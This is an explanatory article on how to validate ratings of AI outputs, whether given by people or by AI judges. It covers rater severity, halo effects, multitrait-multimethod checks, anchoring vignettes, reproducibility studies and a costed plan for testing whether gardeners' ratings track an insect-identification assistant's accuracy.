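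Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. The raters scored coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. By the raw averages, T5 was the best language model. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. An unusually strict rater who preferred the middle of the scale had given some of the ratings for one of these two models.

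This shows how a correction could change which AI model a company chooses, but the new ranking is less certain than it looks. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of an article, and in that design a strict rater lowers every system's average by about the same amount, so it is surprising that the order changed so much. The researchers could not estimate one statistical model for all the systems, so they fitted a separate one to each. Estimates from separate models are comparable only if they are on the same scale, and each rater's estimated severity varied from system to system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept.

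AI judges can also differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at .47 to .56, but the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Correlations don't reflect this difference, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Replacing a judge with another version shifted scores by up to 133 points, so an apparent fall in quality from one month to the next may be due only to a change of judge. Having people score 30 to 100 of the essays corrected most of the error that calibration can remove.

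A model of this kind can also reveal faults in the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten items related to hate speech. The language models' ratings agreed well on whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha = .758), but the estimated thresholds for that item were out of order. In a well-functioning scale, each step towards "strongly agree" should be harder than the last. Raters can therefore agree even when the steps of the scale don't work as intended.

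Average ratings of different qualities may not be directly comparable, because people may give high scores more readily for one quality than for another. The term for the item allows for this, as does a similar term in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026). If outputs average 5.5 for satisfaction and 4.5 for correctness, users may be stricter about correctness, so the one-point gap does not show that the outputs are more satisfying than correct.

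However, the Rasch model can't show whether correctness and satisfaction are different qualities. The equation has only one θ for each output, so entering both ratings as items assumes that they measure the same quality. It is safer to correct each rating for severity separately and then examine how the corrected ratings are related.

### Ratings that agree too well

A halo effect can make ratings of different qualities agree. In an early example, teachers' ratings for intelligence correlated at .63 with their ratings for voice quality, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike thought was unreasonably high. A shared question format can also make ratings agree, for example when some people choose the same number for every question on a page.

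Shared formats affect automatic tests too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 AI models. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing requests, two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly if both were meant to measure the same concept (coefficient .138), but a shared scoring format was a stronger predictor (.275). Some concepts and formats tended to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate completely.

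Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to expose this kind of agreement. The researcher measures at least two attributes with at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Suppose users rate 300 answers for correctness and satisfaction. Experts also check each answer against the facts, and the researcher records how often users save each answer, as a sign of satisfaction that doesn't depend on a questionnaire. The correlations are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

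| | Correctness: users' rating | Satisfaction: users' rating | Correctness: expert check | Satisfaction: saved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: users' rating | (.80) | | | |
| Satisfaction: users' rating | .70 | (.85) | | |
| Correctness: expert check | .35 | .25 | (.90) | |
| Satisfaction: saved answers | .30 | .45 | .15 | (.75) |

The bracketed figures are high enough that unreliability should not distort the rest of the table much. Users' correctness ratings correlate at .35 with the expert check, and their satisfaction ratings correlate at .45 with saved answers. In both cases, two different methods of measuring the same attribute agree to some extent, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity.

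These two figures should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither an attribute nor a method, and they are. Satisfaction ratings correlate at .25 with the expert check, and correctness ratings at .30 with saved answers. The users' ratings therefore contain some information specific to each attribute, although .35 is only a little higher than .30.

The .70 correlation between users' correctness and satisfaction ratings is a bad sign. A correctness rating should correlate more strongly with an expert's check of correctness than with a satisfaction rating from the same form, but here the correlation with the expert's check is much weaker. The two independent measures, the expert's check and the count of saved answers, correlate at only .15, which suggests that correctness and satisfaction are not so closely related themselves. This comparison is imperfect because the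 two measures use different methods. In Campbell and Fiske's ideal design, each method measures both attributes.

Correcting for unreliability doesn't solve the problem with the ratings. The .35 becomes .41 (.35/√(.80 × .90)), but the .70 becomes .85. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend making such corrections routinely, because raw correlations mix real differences between attributes with differences in measurement error. Their approach requires several items for each combination of attribute and method, so a researcher with a single correctness item can't use it.

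Campbell and Fiske found that real tables often looked worse than this one. In data from 1934 on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, but the test's very low reliability (.28) would have weakened any correlation.

*Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) reports a table that looks much better. Three AI graders scored learners on three skills in working with AI. Scores for the same skill from different graders correlated at .49 on average, while scores for different skills from the same grader correlated at .08. But the study deliberately combined strength in one skill with weakness in another, which partly explains the low correlation. Three AI graders are also quite similar methods, and Campbell and Fiske regarded agreement between similar methods as closer to reliability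 than to validity.

A high correlation between two ratings on one form isn't always an artefact. The .70 in the invented table could mean that people are pleased with answers they believe to be correct, whether or not the answers are. One test is to have some users rate only correctness and others only satisfaction, then correlate the average ratings of each answer. If the correlation stays near .70, one person's mood or habits on the form cannot explain it. Sunkavalli similarly asked AI judges for each part of an essay's score in a separate request, which halved the halo effect.

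## How can a rating be validated before it is used to judge a system?

Statistical corrections can remove some errors after a study, such as differences in raters' severity, but they can't show how people understood the question. Researchers can find such problems more easily by testing the rating before the study, and the tests they need depend on the claim they want to make. A company that wants to know whether gardeners like its insect assistant has to check that they understand the question. To compare gardeners in two countries, it also has to check that both groups use the scale in the same way. If it treats high ratings as a sign of accuracy, it has to compare the ratings with the answers' actual accuracy.

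### Do people understand the question?

In a cognitive interview, a person thinks aloud while answering a question so that the researcher can hear how they interpret it. Paradis, Murillo and colleagues (2025) used this method on a questionnaire about Google's AI coding tools in *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*. Each engineer read a question aloud, put it in their own words, explained how they would answer it and gave an answer. They also read the response scale aloud and suggested improvements.

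Nine engineers tested the questions about the coding task and the tools, and eight tested those about background and attitudes to AI. The second round led to major changes, even to questions that other organisations had already published. Some questions were vague or asked two things at once, and some response scales confused people. The researchers removed one question, added one, substantially changed two, edited another slightly and rewrote several items and scales.

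One of the published questions, from the software company JetBrains, asked how likely developers were to delegate various activities to an AI with humanlike performance. Google's final version asks what they would do with a highly accurate assistant, and the options include delegating fully, supervising closely and doing the work themselves. Engineers may disagree about what counts as "likely", but they can picture themselves supervising an AI closely.

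The final questionnaire asks separately about accuracy, code quality and satisfaction, and each question has an "I'm not sure" option. Oddly, it still asks engineers after the task how far they "expect the AI to produce high quality code in this task", although the AI has already produced the code.

Interviews with so few people tend to find common problems but miss rare ones. If one person in five misreads a question, nine interviews have an 87% chance of including at least one person who does (1 − 0.8⁹). If one in 20 misreads it, the chance is only 37%. Attanasio and Mortezapour interviewed five students about their Italian questionnaire and made only minor changes, but five interviews have about a one-in-three chance of missing a misreading that affects one person in five.

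Interviews are still useful when the form defines the word being rated. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, had 20 people evaluate the honesty of AI-written texts. They defined honesty as covering correctness, relevance, completeness and faithfulness to the source text. In interviews after the ratings, 45% of participants still reported difficulty judging whether a text was honest. Many thought of honesty as a matter of emotion, or felt they would need to know the author's intentions.

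The other questions on a form can also change how people read an item. *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) repeated an evaluation of the fluency of computer-written scientific definitions. One of its two raters counted factual accuracy as part of fluency. The original evaluation had a separate task for accuracy, which would have discouraged this reading. It is therefore best to show interviewees the complete form rather than one item at a time.

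The table shows how a researcher might rewrite three items about an insect assistant.

| Original item | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was correct and useful. | People who find it correct but useless have no accurate response. | "The assistant named the right insect." Separately: "The answer helped me decide what to do." |
| How reasonable was the answer? | Each person chooses a meaning. | "How likely is it that a careful person who saw only this photo would name the same insect?" |
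| How accurate is the assistant? | People may remember different answers and disagree about what "very accurate" means. | "Of the 20 answers you have just seen, how many do you think were right?" |

The replacement for "reasonable" covers only one of the word's meanings. The count in the last row has the extra advantage that the researcher can compare it with the true number.

Even plainly worded questions need testing. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which can be unclear when the image shows a wolf, a toy dog or half a dog.

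### Do different groups use the scale alike?

People can understand a question in the same way and still disagree about what deserves a 4. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's longest life expectancy but also by far its highest rate of self-reported illness, while Bihar, with poor medical facilities, had some of the lowest rates of reported illness.

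King and colleagues proposed measuring such differences with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Respondents rate their own situation and then each fictional person's on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the vignette ratings show how people use the scale.

Suppose gardeners in two countries rate their satisfaction with an assistant from 1 to 7, then rate how satisfied three fictional users are. Mei's assistant misidentifies an insect twice and stops responding, Kofi's needs three photos to identify it correctly, and Rosa's identifies it at once and explains what to do about it. The table shows invented ratings by one gardener from each country.

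| | Mei | Kofi | Rosa | Own satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Ben is more satisfied than Ana by this measure, although Ana appears more satisfied. He places himself level with Rosa, while she places herself between Kofi and Rosa. Three vignettes allow seven positions: below Mei, level with her, between her and Kofi, and so on up to above Rosa. Ana is in the fifth and Ben in the sixth.

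The correction depends on three assumptions. First, people apply the same standards to themselves as to the fictional users. Ana might violate this if she is more forgiving of an assistant she chose herself. Second, everyone sees the same level of satisfaction in each story, apart from random differences. This would fail if gardeners in Ben's country found it no trouble to take three photos. Third, both groups understand the question in the same way.

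For correctness ratings, researchers can have everyone rate the same few outputs, so they don't need fictional users. This also provides the overlap between raters needed to correct for differences in their severity.

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, describes a check against an eye test. Slovakian participants did substantially better on the test than Chinese participants but rated their own eyesight lower. After correction with the vignettes, the ratings agreed with the test. This is encouraging, but with only two countries, a correction has an even chance of getting the order right by luck. The guide recommends asking people about their own situation first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. It reports usually using five to seven vignettes in international surveys and suggests that far fewer may be enough within one culture.

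A scale with several items can also be tested for measurement invariance. Suppose equally satisfied gardeners in two countries answer four satisfaction items, but those in one country are stricter about whether an explanation has enough detail. If they rate the item on detail one point lower, their average over the four items falls by 0.25, although they are no less satisfied.

To test for this, the researcher fits the same factor model to both groups. If the same items belong together in both countries and are equally strongly related to overall satisfaction, it is safer to compare correlations between the countries. To compare averages, people who are equally satisfied overall must also have the same expected answer to each item in both countries. In the example, the item about detail fails this last check.

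However, if people in one country rate all four items a point lower, their ratings look the same as lower satisfaction. King and colleagues make a related objection to methods that compare each question with the average of the others, because these methods assume that the others are unbiased. Vignettes can reveal a shift that affects every item, so they complement measurement invariance analysis. Menold, Biddle and colleagues combined the two methods in a study of refugees, *Reducing Cross-Cultural Comparability Bias Obtained with Measurement Invariance Analysis*.

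### Does the rating respond to the right things?

A known-groups test compares ratings of outputs that the researcher already knows differ. For example, people should rate a deliberately impaired system lower than a working one, as they did for three of the four impaired customer service agents. Researchers can also use empty explanations, like those in the pension experiment, to test whether people are rating the information or just the presence of text.

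A rating can easily pass such a test if the bad outputs are terrible. A more useful test includes small mistakes as well as glaring ones, and some that users cannot see. A satisfaction rating that does not fall because of a hidden mistake is not necessarily faulty, since users can be satisfied until they discover it.

Researchers should also vary things the rating ought to ignore. In a hypothetical experiment, people rate the correctness of right and wrong answers from 1 to 7, and each answer appears in both a plain and a polished style. The table shows the average ratings.

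| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Wrong answer | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Wrong answers score 1.3 points lower on average, so people notice many of the mistakes, and a test that compared only right and wrong answers would make the rating look good. That test would miss the effect of the polished style, which adds 0.9 points on average and raises the ratings of wrong answers twice as much as those of right ones. As a result, a polished assistant that is right only 30% of the time would average 4.90, slightly more than the 4.84 for a plain assistant that is right 90% of the time.

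This test works only if both styles make the same claims. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single facts before checking it, so that fluent prose influences the rater less. A researcher can use the same list of facts to confirm that polishing an answer did not add or remove anything. The problem of fluency influencing raters is common. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, nine used ratings of this kind to assess whether AI answers were factually correct and complete.

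### Does it predict the outcome?

If a company claims that an assistant saves people time, it should measure how long people take with and without it. Elangovan and colleagues describe an old experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. They suggest that people may similarly like AI-drafted emails that don't help them finish sooner.

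The most direct test of such a claim is to compare ratings with an independent criterion, but errors in the criterion can make good ratings look bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and an expert mislabels 5% of both the right and the wrong answers. On average, the expert will label 47.5 of the wrong answers as wrong, along with 47.5 of the 950 right ones. Half of the answers labelled wrong are therefore right. A user with perfect judgement would accept them and seem to miss half of all mistakes.

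A second expert can help. If both experts have the same error rate but make their errors independently, about 95% of the answers that both label as wrong really are wrong. However, experts who learned from the same textbook may share its errors, which would make their agreement less reassuring.

AI judges can share errors too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared their conclusions with human votes on 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear preference. Two judges each agreed with people on 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree would not have removed that error. Requiring a third, less accurate judge to agree with another judge removed most of the third judge's errors, but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs.

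### Do new raters give the same result?

A rating can pass all these tests and still give a different result with new raters. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 evaluations of language systems, each repeated once or twice by other researchers. For each system, it reports the variation between the original and repeated scores as a percentage of the average score, corrected for small samples. Variation of up to about 10% counts as good, up to about 30% as medium and anything higher as poor. By these limits, 8 of the 26 evaluations had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor.

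Rankings often stayed the same even when scores changed. Of the eight repetitions reported in 2025, five ranked every pair of systems in the original order. In one of those five, readability ratings fell by 0.57 to 0.94 points on a five-point scale. But when a study of how well systems preserved a sentence's meaning was repeated, the system that had scored highest fell from 90.3 out of 100 to 45.8 and came last.

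Two repetitions used the same 300 scientific definitions, written by three systems. Li and colleagues repeated the fluency ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the judgements of factual accuracy. The last two columns show the percentage of definitions in which both raters found an error.

| System | Fluency, original | Fluency, repeated | Errors, original | Errors, repeated |
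|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 1.81 | 67% | 54% |

The systems ranked in the same order for fluency, although every score fell. The large differences in factual errors disappeared. Each system wrote 100 definitions, so the remaining gap of six points between the highest and lowest error rates could easily be due to chance.

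Two psychology PhD students, the new raters of factual accuracy, reported spending about three hours on average, or 36 seconds per definition, which left little time to look anything up. Their agreement about whether a definition contained an error was .47 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with .59 in the original study. Agreement about how serious the errors were fell from .55 to .13. Two medical students who judged only the medical definitions agreed more on both questions (.68 and .51), which suggests that knowing the subject helps. All the raters wanted clearer examples of different levels of inaccuracy.

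Belz and colleagues also had language models judge the definitions, and the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters. The researchers conclude that the original result is more likely to be right. This is plausible, but DExperts also produced the least fluent definitions, so the language models and the original raters may both have mistaken clumsy writing for factual errors.

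Across the 26 evaluations, results tended to be more stable with more raters and fewer response options. They were also more stable when raters compared systems with each other instead of scoring each one separately (average variation of 16%, against 23%). Part of this difference arises because best-worst scoring gives a system a point when it is chosen as best and takes one away when it is chosen as worst. The systems' scores therefore always average zero, so stricter raters can't lower all of them, as they can on a five-point scale.

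Comparisons also take longer. In Popp and colleagues' study, people needed 61 minutes to compare eight texts in pairs and 26 minutes to rate them one by one. GPT-4 came first with every method, but the order of the other models varied. The study had only five people per method, so it can't show which order was right.

The same person can also change their mind. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings near the middle of a scale tend to be the least consistent, which makes it harder to compare two fairly good systems. Having some raters repeat part of the task a week later shows how much variation to expect.

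### A plan for comparing two assistants

Suppose the company behind the gardener's assistant regularly develops new versions and can't afford to have experts check the answers each time. It wants to use gardeners' ratings to decide whether version B is more accurate than version A. It has to test whether B makes fewer mistakes if gardeners rate its answers as more correct. The company decides in advance that it needs to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy.

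The main item is "How likely is it that the assistant named the right insect?", with answers from 0 to 100. In a separate item, people rate how satisfied they would be with the answer if they had asked the question themselves. Eight gardeners think aloud while completing a draft of each form.

The researchers collect 120 photos of insects that specialists have already identified by examining the specimens. For each photo, they write a right answer and a plausible wrong one, each in both A's style and B's. This gives 480 answers. Someone who did not write them checks that the two versions of each answer contain the same claims.

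The company then recruits 300 gardeners who resemble its users. Each person sees 40 photos with one answer per photo. Thirty answers are right and only ten are wrong, because a larger share of wrong answers could make people suspicious. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers are in each style.

Half the gardeners rate only correctness and the other half only satisfaction, so neither rating can influence the other. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), example ratings swayed people slightly more when they judged two qualities together than when they judged one per screen. With separate groups, the satisfaction ratings can also be left out, since they are not evidence of accuracy.

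The company needs to know how far apart the ratings of right and wrong answers are, and how much B's style changes the ratings when the content is the same. Suppose right answers average 75 and wrong ones 45. Making an assistant 10 percentage points more accurate would then raise its average rating by 3 points (a tenth of the 30-point gap). If B's style alone can shift the average by 3 points or more, the company can't tell whether a rise of that size comes from better accuracy or from style.

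The company therefore accepts the rating only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect of style lies between −3 and 3 points. If each person's average difference between the two styles has a standard deviation of 10 points, 150 people give a margin of error of 1.6 points. A rating unaffected by style would then have about a 91% chance of passing. Differences between photos widen the interval somewhat, which is one reason to use 120 photos in total, even though each person sees only 40.

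Suppose B's style raises ratings by 5 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 6.6. The rating fails, because the style alone would look like a 17-point improvement in accuracy (5/30). The company should write down this rule before collecting any ratings, so that it can't relax the limit after seeing the result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of p < .005 for new claims about the effects of AI. Using that threshold here would require about 230 people instead of 150 for the same chance of passing.

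A rating that passes still needs a check on real answers, because B's mistakes may be more convincing than the errors the researchers invented. Experts check a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. The guidelines suggest setting a minimum for agreement between the experts, for example an intraclass correlation above .70. If the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers is 15 points instead of 30, a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the average rating by only 1.5 points, which is less than the study's margin of error, so the rating would fail after all.

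### Is it worth the cost?

At €12 an hour, the rate Popp and colleagues paid, 300 gardeners working 20 minutes each would cost €1,200. Preparing the material costs more. Writing and checking 480 answers at three minutes each takes 24 hours, and the experts need further time to review real answers. Paradis and colleagues spent almost a year on their project, although it also included designing a coding task and running a controlled experiment.

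For a single decision, checking real answers directly may take less work than validating a rating. If the two versions are about 80% and 90% accurate, an expert who checks 200 answers from each can estimate the difference to within about 7 percentage points. This takes 20 hours at three minutes per answer and requires no ratings. Validating the rating is worth the effort if the company will use it many times, although a new version with a different style needs a new style test. It is also worthwhile if the company wants to know which mistakes users believe.

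A small team can leave out the satisfaction group, and it needs vignettes and a test of measurement invariance only if it compares different groups of users. It should keep the interviews, which take a day or two, and a smaller set of right and wrong answers in both styles. With 30 raters, the margin of error for the effect of style is about 3.6 points, so the team can't show that the effect is small enough to ignore. But it would almost certainly detect a shift of 8 points, in which case it should have an expert check the answers instead. Participants' pay would come to about €120.
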